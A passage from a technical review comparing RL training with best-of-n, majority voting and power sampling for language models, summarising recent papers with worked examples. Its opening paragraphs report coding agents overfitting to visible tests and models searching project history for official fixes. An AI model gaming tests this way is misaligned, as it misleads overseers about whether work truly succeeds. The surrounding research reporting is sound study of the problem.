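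Tests are more likely to miss faults in larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build software from a specification and visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Stronger models had smaller gaps. The agents were searching for programs that passed, not being trained with RL, so this over-optimisation happened without any change to the weights.

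It is less clear how much today's leading models game their tests because of RL. In November 2026, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave such models hard coding problems in an environment where the solution was not available. Nearly all of them still looked for it, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. Gui blames RL environments that leak their answers, which is plausible, but a test of finished models cannot confirm it. A month later, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

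Developers can correct a faulty reward during training by having people or a more reliable checker review a sample of the answers. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward rose while its answers became less accurate. A correction based on reviews of some of those answers reversed the decline, so a developer may not need a perfect checker for every answer.

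## Choosing among samples compared with training

A developer who can score a model's answers can either train the model on the scores or leave the weights alone, sample several answers to each query and return the best one. Choosing among samples can't cause forgetting, because it doesn't change the model's behaviour on other tasks. The drawback is that it requires extra computation for every query, since returning the best of 32 answers means generating all 32.

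### Two ways to choose

Best-of-n needs a scorer when the model is used, to pick the highest-scoring of the n answers. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, returns the most common final answer. It needs no scorer, only a way to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy with whole numbers, but voting doesn't work for essays because every sample is different.

Majority voting makes a model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a vote among nine answers is right 73% of the time and a vote among 25 is right 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 27% of the time with nine answers and 15% with 25. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves more generally that, with enough samples, the vote almost certainly picks the right answer or its wrong rival according to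 which is likelier.

On hard questions, the right answer is often not the model's most likely one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and found that majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy can still rise when most questions are harmed, because a fall from 5% to zero counts as much in these figures as a rise from 60% to 100%. Trusting the vote only when the samples largely agreed changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points compared with always taking a vote of 64 samples, because agreement was a poor guide to correctness.

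### The target that RL and best-of-n share

In theory, best-of-n and RL with a KL limit aim at nearly the same distribution of answers. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that among all models within a given KL divergence of the base model, exactly one has the highest expected reward. It gives answer y the probability

p(y) × e^(α × r(y)) / Z

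where p(y) is the base model's probability, r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 100%. A looser limit means a larger α. For RL with a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, α is 1/β.

Suppose the base model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If e^α is 4, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by 4. The weights are then 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2, which makes the ideal probabilities 10% for A, 24% for B and 65% for C.

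Best-of-4 returns C if at least one of the four samples is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. It returns A only if all four samples are A, which happens 6% of the time, and B the remaining 35%. This distribution and the one given by the ideal weights are both 0.56 nats from the base model. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.55 with the ideal weights and to 1.53 with best-of-4.

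The small difference arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, while the formula also uses their size. If C's reward were 20 instead of 2, best-of-4 would return it no more often. Yang and colleagues also prove that if a method stays within the same KL limit and its average reward is ε below the ideal, its distribution is at most α × ε nats from the ideal one. Here that bound is 1.39 × 0.023, or about 0.03 nats.

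They also prove that best-of-n and the ideal become equivalent as answers get longer, if the limit is Δ nats and n is e^Δ. The proof assumes that the model picks each token independently of the others and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for the tokens. The theorem helps explain why best-of-n competes so well with RL, but doesn't guarantee this for real language models, which don't pick tokens independently.

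Even where the equivalence holds, a limit of 5 nats requires about 150 samples, and a limit of 20 nats requires almost 500 million. The theorem also treats each prompt separately, but real RL updates weights that all prompts share.

Soft best-of-n, a smoothed version of best-of-n, matches the formula more closely. It samples n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(α × r). When α is zero, it picks each sample with equal probability, and when α is very large, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves that the output of soft best-of-n converges to the ideal RL distribution as n grows, if the reward is bounded. In the example, as n grows, soft best-of-n with e^α = 4 would settle at 10%, 24% and 65%, whereas ordinary best-of-n would eventually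 always return C.

### Why more samples can give worse answers

Always returning C would be ideal if the scorer were perfect. But suppose that one answer in a thousand is D, which is worthless but is rated 3 by the scorer. The scorer is still almost always right, but best-of-n favours the answers it overrates. The table gives each answer's probability in per cent, and the last column gives the average true quality, with D counted as 0.

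| Method | A | B | C | D | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.9 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Ideal weights for the faulty scores, e^α = 4 | 10.1 | 24.2 | 64.5 | 1.3 | 1.53 |
| Best-of-4 | 6.2 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 0.4 | 1.52 |
| Best-of-25 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 97.2 | 2.5 | 1.95 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 0.74 |
| Pessimistic sampling (described below) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 1.98 |

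With 25 samples, the set almost certainly contains a C. Further samples mainly add more chances of a D, and with a thousand the result is hardly better than a single answer from the base model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general bound. It depends on coverage, which is the target model's probability for an answer divided by the base model's, averaged over the target's answers. If the target always gives C, which the base model gives 20% of the time, the coverage number is 5. A higher number means that good answers are rarer in the base model. With rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most roughly

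C/n + √(n × ε²)

where C is now the coverage number, ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the base model's answers, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the samples. The second grows, because a badly overrated answer is more likely to be there too.

With the best possible n, the guarantee is roughly the cube root of C × ε². Huang and colleagues prove that some method can achieve the square root, which is smaller, and that no method can do better in general. If C is 50 and ε² is 0.0001, the cube root is 0.17 and the square root is 0.07.

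Their own method achieves the square root. It gives each answer the weight

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

and works in two steps:

1. Sample n answers and choose λ so that the weights average 1.
2. Go through the samples and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one accepted.

The weight rises linearly with the score, so no answer's probability can grow beyond a fixed multiple, however many samples the method draws. In the table, β is 0.2 and λ comes to 1.01. A and B get no weight, C becomes about five times as likely and D about ten times, which leaves D at only 1%. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism, because the method limits how much a high score can raise the probability of an answer that the base model rarely gives.

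Huang and colleagues found that the pessimistic method had the clearest advantage with poor scorers. They sampled 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. On GSM8K with the weakest scorer, best-of-n cut accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method left it about the same. With the strongest scorers, the two methods performed about equally well. The setup favoured the pessimistic method, since they tuned β but fixed n at 8,192, and the table shows how much a well-chosen n can help.

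Whether best-of-n needs replacing depends on how one measures success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a method by how often people would prefer its answer to the base model's, and the scorer by how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the method of Huang and colleagues, whose paper Block also co-wrote, can be arbitrarily worse. These measures suit chatbots, whose reward models learn from comparisons and give scores with no natural units. Sriraman and Block also confirm that best-of-n still deteriorates when n is too large, and they propose a simpler variant that provably does not.

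In practice, much depends on the choice of n. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use logged answers to estimate how well each n would do. Their cautious rule picks the n with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over the base model. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, sampled from a model with 1 billion parameters and found that with a weak scorer, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, while soft best-of-n, the smoothed version, was less affected.

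### Mathematics: the answers are there to be found

Competition mathematics is the best case for sampling. In the GRPO run that Yue and colleagues followed, the base model solved far more problems in 256 attempts than the RL-trained model solved in one. With a perfect checker, the base model could therefore match the RL-trained model's single-attempt accuracy using far fewer than 256 samples.

Without such a checker, much of this potential goes unused. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on the MATH dataset, choosing among the same 8,192 samples per question raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 42% with one scorer and by only 3% with another. The whole difference came from how well each scorer identified right answers.

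### Facts: the right answer loses the vote

The result is the opposite for recalling facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked models short factual questions to be answered without reasoning or looking anything up. They trained the models with GRPO, using a larger model to judge each answer right or wrong, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RL.

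| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Voting among 32 answers from the untrained models brought only marginal gains on the first three benchmarks, and voting among 8, 16 or 64 did no better. Reasoning step by step before answering helped more, but inconsistently and much less than RL. RL also raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 34.6% to 49.6%, so model size doesn't explain the result.

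On Natural Questions, the untrained models needed 16 or 32 attempts to match what the RL-trained models achieved in one or two, and by 256 attempts most of the gap had closed. The right answer was usually among the untrained models' samples but was not the most common one, so voting missed it. RL must therefore have changed which answer the models gave most often, since merely making their most common answer more likely would have done no better than voting.

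RL mainly helped models give right answers that were already fairly accessible to them. Among questions a model had got wrong, RL corrected about 52% when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, and 6% to 13% when it had never appeared. On SimpleQA, the models started at about 4%, so RL had too few right answers to reinforce. Some of the gains elsewhere may come from guessing, which a reward of 1 or 0 encourages.

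In principle, best-of-32 with a perfect checker would have rivalled RL here too. But anyone who can check a fact can usually look up the answer instead of using the model. RL needs answers only for its training questions, and the benefit carries over to questions with no answers supplied.

### Drawings: too many samples to be practical

For some tasks, sampling falls short even when a scorer is available. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write code that draws a picture from a description. The reward was zero if the code failed to produce an image. Otherwise it depended on a separate vision model's measure of how well the image matched the description. Training raised the model's score from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100 on a test of whether drawings had the right colours, positions and numbers of objects.

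Chen and colleagues then used best-of-n to compare an early checkpoint from the run, after 30 steps, with later ones, using the same number of samples for each. The later checkpoints did better throughout, but their lead shrank as n grew. Extending this trend in a straight line, they estimated that the early checkpoint would catch up at between 1 million and 100 million samples. They contrast this with Yue and colleagues' results in mathematics, where base models caught up after hundreds or thousands of samples.

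This is a long extrapolation. The later checkpoint also gets a million samples, so matching a single drawing from it would take fewer. The scores come from the vision model that supplied the training reward, so they may overstate the real difference in quality. But the other measures of drawing quality also improved greatly with RL, and even if the estimate is ten times too high, generating that many samples would be impractical.

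Drawings are built from parts, which probably explains much of the difference. The model divided objects into more parts as training went on, and a motorcycle that had four parts at step 30 had eight by step 900. If a model draws each of eight parts well 20% of the time, independently, best-of-n would need about 390,000 samples on average to find a drawing with all eight done well. RL can reward a drawing with three good parts over one with two, make good parts more common, and sample the next drawings from the improved model.

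### When sampling is enough

These cases suggest that sampling can replace training when the base model finds a good answer reasonably often and the scorer rarely mistakes a bad answer for a good one. The two conditions are linked. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. If the model's success rate is p, that answer is right with probability

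p / (p + f × (1 − p))

When a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, 92% of the answers it accepts are correct if the model succeeds 10% of the time. That share falls to 50% if the model succeeds 1% of the time, and to 9% if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't change these figures. The checker's error rate therefore has to be well below the model's success rate, and a checker that is good enough for easy problems may be useless for hard ones.

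Better selection cannot help if none of the samples is right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studied methods that replace the majority answer with another sample, and found that the lack of a right answer among the samples limited their gains. RL also struggles when no sample is right, as SimpleQA shows, but partial credit or practice on related problems can sometimes make a first right answer more likely.

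### Using both

A developer can combine the two methods, because best-of-n works with almost any model, including one already trained with PPO or DPO. However, ordinary RL tends to make a model's answers more alike, which reduces the benefit of drawing several.

Training can take the later selection into account. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods that reward the model for the answer that best-of-n would return, rather than for its average answer. The model then learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and variety helps more as n grows. One such method, which *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) uses as a baseline, rewards only the top answer in each group, by its score minus the runner-up's. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the best gets 0.2 and the others get nothing. Repeating the best answer doesn't raise the group's maximum, so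 the method does little to encourage near-copies.

Developers who don't have the compute to generate n answers per query can instead train the model to reproduce what best-of-n would have returned. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes several attempts to do this with a single sample per query. This moves the extra computation from each query to training, but it changes the weights again, so developers have to retest for losses on other tasks.

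## Sampling from a sharpened base model, and what training adds beyond it

Best-of-n needs a scorer, and majority voting needs answers that a program can compare. Power sampling, introduced by Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, needs neither. It draws whole answers in proportion to the base model's own probability raised to a power:

p(y)^α / Z

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y, α is greater than 1 (usually 4), and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The method uses no reward or training, so it can test the popular explanation that RL merely sharpens the base model, moving probability towards answers that were already likely. If that is right, sharpening the model directly should bring similar gains.

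### Whole answers and single tokens

Raising the probability of each whole answer to the power of 4 makes an answer that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely. This is different from setting the sampling temperature to 1/4, which applies the same power to each token's probability as the model generates the answer.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A leads to ten equally likely continuations, and B leads to one continuation with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Each answer starting with A has a probability of 0.06, while B's main answer has a probability of 0.36. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power before normalising, so it starts with B 99% of the time. Sampling at the equivalent low temperature applies the exponent to each token separately. The first token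 therefore depends only on 0.6^4 and 0.4^4, and it is A 84% of the time.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as a single factor. Power sampling gives each possible next token the weight

p(token)^α × ζ(token)

where ζ is the sum, over every possible continuation, of the continuation's probability to the power α. Low temperature leaves ζ out. In the example, ζ is 0.001 for A and 0.656 for B, which outweighs A's higher starting probability. Karan and Du argue that this look-ahead suits reasoning, where a tempting early step can lead only to unconvincing continuations.

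The same property can lower accuracy. If A's ten continuations were different routes to the right answer and B's were wrong, power sampling would cut accuracy from 60% to under 1%. A majority vote would give the right answer, because it pools all the solutions that end in the same answer.

### Drawing a sample by rewriting

Calculating Z would require adding up every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only ever compares two versions of a text:

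1. Write a first block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Keep the new version with probability min(1, (p_new / p_old)^α × q_old / q_new), and otherwise go back to the old one. Here q is the probability that the low-temperature rewriting would produce that version.
4. After ten attempted rewrites, add another block and repeat until the answer is complete.

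In the example, suppose the current text is one of A's ten answers and the rewrite is B's main answer. The rewrite is 6 times as likely, which gives a factor of 1,296. The correction for q roughly halves this to 656, so the sampler always accepts the rewrite. It would accept the reverse change only once in 656 attempts on average.

With enough rewrites, the sampler returns each answer exactly as often as the formula requires. However, the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text, and Karan and Du stop at ten per block. Even with that limit, the sampler generates about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewrites per block, T the answer's length and B the block size, both in tokens. This ratio doesn't depend on α. It is 8.8 for the average MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens, and would be 78 for an answer of 6,000 tokens with the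 same block size.

### The comparison with GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with versions of the same models they had trained using GRPO on the MATH dataset. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
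| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics without using any known answers. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, achieved three-fifths to four-fifths of power sampling's gain on MATH-500. The Phi results are a weak test because GRPO hardly improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

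The programming results are also doubtful. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured 64.0% on HumanEval for the base Qwen2.5-7B, almost twice Karan and Du's figure and higher than the GRPO score in the table. Much of the apparent gain from power sampling on HumanEval may therefore come from an unusually low starting score.

Power sampling preserved variety. Azizi and colleagues found that it solved about 98% of MATH-500 problems when given 16 attempts at each, while the GRPO model levelled off near 90%, showing the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had documented. The difference matters to anyone who can check answers. It is also slightly odd, because a heavily sharpened distribution should itself have less variety.

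### Faster samplers

The original sampler is slow because it must do its rewrites one after another. In tests by Azizi and colleagues, it took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary sampling. In 2026, several groups found quicker ways to target the same distribution.

Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. For each likely next token, their method samples a few continuations and uses their probabilities to weight the token. It scored about as well as Karan and Du's method or better, with less than a tenth of the delay.

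Azizi and colleagues' Power-SMC instead writes 64 answers in parallel and gives each a weight. An answer's weight falls faster where the model is less certain of the next token. When a few answers hold most of the weight, the method copies those and drops the others. It took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% with Power-SMC and 70.6% with the original sampler. Power-SMC reduces waiting time more than computation, because it still computes 64 answers to return one.

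Two other methods keep the rewriting but choose its position more carefully. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that a random position usually falls after the important choices, such as whether to prove something by induction or by contradiction, so the sampler keeps revising one line of argument. Their version is more likely to choose positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that the number of rewrites needed grows with the number of decisions instead of the number of tokens. On MATH-500, the change raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 67.4% to 71.9%.

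Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also skip any block in which the model was nearly certain of every token. When both samplers ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same software, their faster variant was 3.5 to 8.5 times as fast as the original on MATH-500 and up to 12.6 times as fast on HumanEval. The fastest setting lowered accuracy on MATH-500.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

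Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of the samplers they examined gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. At α = 4, the original sampler rarely accepts a less probable rewrite, so it moves to a nearby peak in probability and stays there. In a Power-SMC run with 64 answers, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that only about eight answers still carried much weight. By the end, the surviving answers had six distinct beginnings among them. Separate runs can get stuck in different places, which may explain why the answers still vary.

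Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, which generates several answers at low temperature and, at regular intervals, keeps only the most probable partial answers and copies them. This reproduced most of Power-SMC's gains, although it isn't designed to match the power distribution. Pruning during generation seems to matter. When Azizi and colleagues sampled 64 complete answers and returned the most probable, accuracy was 1 to 12 points lower than with Power-SMC on all six combinations of model and test.

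To test whether approximating the power distribution more closely would help, Talwar and colleagues trained a model to match it. As in the previous section, the ideal distribution for RL with a KL penalty weights each answer by p × e^(r/β). If the reward r is β(α − 1) × log p, this weight becomes p × p^(α−1), which is p^α. The trained model came much closer to the target than the samplers did. Yet it was more accurate than low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already fairly good at the task, and the gains were noisy. The benefit seems to come from finding probable answers rather than from matching the power distribution exactly.

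Whether more sharpening helps on a given question depends on which answers are probable. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures this with a gap δ, the average log-probability of right answers minus that of wrong ones under the current sharpened distribution. If P is the chance of a right answer, differentiating it with respect to α gives

rate of change of P = P × (1 − P) × δ

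so accuracy rises with α when the gap is positive and falls when it is negative. Suppose one right solution has a probability of 30%. If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong solutions, a power of 4 raises accuracy to 97%. If a single wrong solution has all 70%, accuracy falls to 3%. Hard problems are more likely to resemble the second case.

### A test on harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues used the same pair of models to test power sampling and several other explanations of RL's gains. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics, without SFT, and removed the AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from the training data. Average accuracy rose from 71.1% to 84.4% on MATH-500, and from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

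Power sampling raised the base model's score on MATH-500 by 2.4 points. Most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems the base model could already solve. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved two problems that ordinary sampling missed, but failed on ten that ordinary sampling solved.

Power sampling did not consistently improve scores on AIME. It scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 16.7% for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, better than ordinary sampling (9.6%) but hardly better than greedy decoding (13.3%). The long answers seem to have caused trouble, as the share with no final answer rose from 12% to 22% and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Repeated text is easy for a language model to predict, so a method that searches for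 probable text could well produce more of it.

Zhou and colleagues did find gains on AIME. With Qwen3-8B-Base on the 2026 problems, low-temperature sampling scored 6.4%, the original power sampler 9.5% and their own version 10.3%. Zhang and colleagues tested the same base model on the 2024 and 2025 problems, where ordinary sampling already scored 20% to 21% and power sampling scored slightly lower. The scores are not directly comparable because the two groups used different problems and length limits. Still, power sampling seems to help most when the starting score is low for reasons other than problem difficulty.

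### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues next looked for the choices that do produce RL's gain. At every step, they compared the base model's most likely token with the RL-trained model's. If the two differed, they used the RL-trained model's token; otherwise, they sampled from the base model as usual. The top tokens differed at about 4% of positions. The table gives percentage scores on the 120 AIME problems.

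| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, with the base model's own favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| RL-trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Borrowing the tokens recovered 90.5% of RL's gain in pass@1, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. The RL-trained model's answers usually begin "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. The 35% figure is uncertain, because forcing "Alright, I" recovered only 17%, and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs.

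The later tokens mattered more. In 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% involved words such as "Wait" that signal a pause for checking. Inserting "Wait" at set points cut accuracy to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on choosing both the right word and the right position.

Intervening at 4% of positions is a larger change than it sounds. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 tokens from the RL-trained model, and the base model continued from every one of them. The answers were also nearly twice as long as the base model's usual 3,248 tokens and about as long as the RL-trained model's, so some of the improvement may come from reasoning for longer. The method can show where the gain arises, but it cannot replace the training because it runs the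 RL-trained model at every step.

The combination did keep more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead is statistically significant over the RL-trained model but falls just short of significance over the base model. Picking each complete answer at random from one of the two models, in proportions that gave the same pass@1 as the combination, solved only 61.5%. A system can evidently make the better choices that RL teaches while keeping more variety than RL training leaves.

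These results alone do not rule out sharpening, because power sampling can also favour a token that isn't the base model's most likely one, as it does with B in the earlier example. The evidence against sharpening on AIME comes from combining the two experiments, which show that other choices by the base model would have helped and that power sampling did not find them.

### Probability as the reward

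The samplers may be too weak, so a fairer test would sharpen the model by RL. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares two RL-trained versions of each model that differ only in their reward. One was rewarded for right answers. The other's reward was the log-probability that the base model gave to its answer, whether or not the answer was right. The table gives pass@1 in per cent. HMMT is another hard mathematics competition.

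| Model and test | Before | Power sampling | Probability reward, best checkpoint | Probability reward, end of training | Reward for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 38.2 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
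| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

Rewarding probability helped at first, but then every model collapsed even as the reward kept rising. This is over-optimisation, with the base model's probability as the faulty proxy. The proxy is faulty because it favours short answers. Each extra token can only lower an answer's probability. Twenty tokens with a probability of 80% each have a combined probability of 1.2%, while 600 tokens at 99% each have 0.24%. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power increases the short answer's advantage to more than 500 to 1. When Mittal and colleagues trained with a fixed answer length, the collapse largely disappeared.

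Power samplers avoid this collapse, probably because they don't optimise fully. In Karan and Du's tests, power sampling made answers slightly longer than usual, whereas full optimisation would make them shorter.

Rewarding right answers gave stable training and higher scores. Combining this reward with sharpening also prevented the collapse if the reward had enough weight. Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.8% on MATH-500 after training towards the power distribution at α = 4, and 65.6% when a heavily weighted reward for right answers was added. Rewarding right answers also raised pass@16 on the hard competitions, from 45.6% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 and from 21.1% to 32.2% on HMMT. Sixteen attempts are too few to reveal the crossover that Yue and colleagues found, but the gain goes well beyond making already reliable answers more reliable.

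The power-sampling column may understate the method's accuracy. With α = 1, the power distribution is the base model itself, so the sampler should match ordinary sampling. Instead, it scored 47.7% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B, more than ten points below ordinary sampling, and 22.4% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B, seven points below. Some difference in the set-up apparently lowered its scores, so power sampling may not be worse than ordinary sampling on these competitions. The training results don't have this problem. At its best checkpoint, the probability reward achieved about half of the task reward's gain on AIME 2024 and a fifth on AIME 2025, though knowing when to stop requires measuring accuracy.

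### How much sharpening explains

Dividing power sampling's gain by RL's gain gives a rough estimate of how much of RL's gain sharpening can explain. The ratio depends on the temperature used to measure the base model's score and on the difficulty of the problems.

| Test | Model | Study | Temperature of "before" score | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Karan and Du | 1 | 87% |
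| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | Karan and Du | 1 | 86% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Mittal and colleagues | 1 | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mittal and colleagues | 1 | 61% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 | 27% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base | Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 | 19% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 | 18% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 | 31% |
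| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 | none |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B-Base | Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 | none |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Mittal and colleagues | 1 | none |

At a temperature of 1, a model often picks unlikely tokens that spoil a good solution, so any method that avoids them will look impressive, including a lower temperature. If the baseline is Karan and Du's low-temperature scores instead, power sampling's share falls to 61% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 70% for Qwen2.5-7B. There was also a larger gain to explain in the Qwen3 runs, where RL added 13 points on MATH-500 even when the baseline was sampled at the lower temperature.

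Sharpening can therefore account for most of a modest RL gain on moderately difficult mathematics, especially in Qwen2.5 models, but for only about a fifth of the gain from the stronger runs on Qwen3. On competition problems, it accounts for little or nothing in most of these tests. The figures from Mittal and colleagues are the least certain because of the α = 1 discrepancy. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. A larger model whose most probable solutions to hard problems are already right might gain more from sharpening, and RL would have less to correct.

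## What training and inference each cost in computation

Sampling methods such as best-of-n and power sampling cost extra on every query, whereas a developer pays for an RL run once. If the two reach the same quality, training is cheaper when

number of queries > training cost / saving per query

Suppose training takes as much computation as generating a million ordinary answers from the base model, and the trained model's answers are twice as long. Each query then takes the equivalent of 2 ordinary answers, compared with 16 for best-of-16 sampling from the base model. The saving of 14 per query offsets the computation spent on training after 1,000,000 / 14, or about 71,000 queries. A public chatbot soon receives that many, but a research team with 500 hard problems would use less computation with best-of-16.

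Training could plausibly take as much computation as generating a million answers. Samyani and Jozdien's run of 100 steps sampled 51,200 answers, while the longest run by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, sampled more than five million. Both runs also used computation to update the weights. The table shows how the break-even point changes under other assumptions.

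| Change to the example | Training cost | Saving per query | Break-even (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 14 | 71,000 |
| Scoring each sample costs a tenth of an answer | 1,000,000 | 15.6 | 64,000 |
| Repairing losses on other tasks adds 30% to training | 1,300,000 | 14 | 93,000 |
| Best-of-4 would be good enough | 1,000,000 | 2 | 500,000 |
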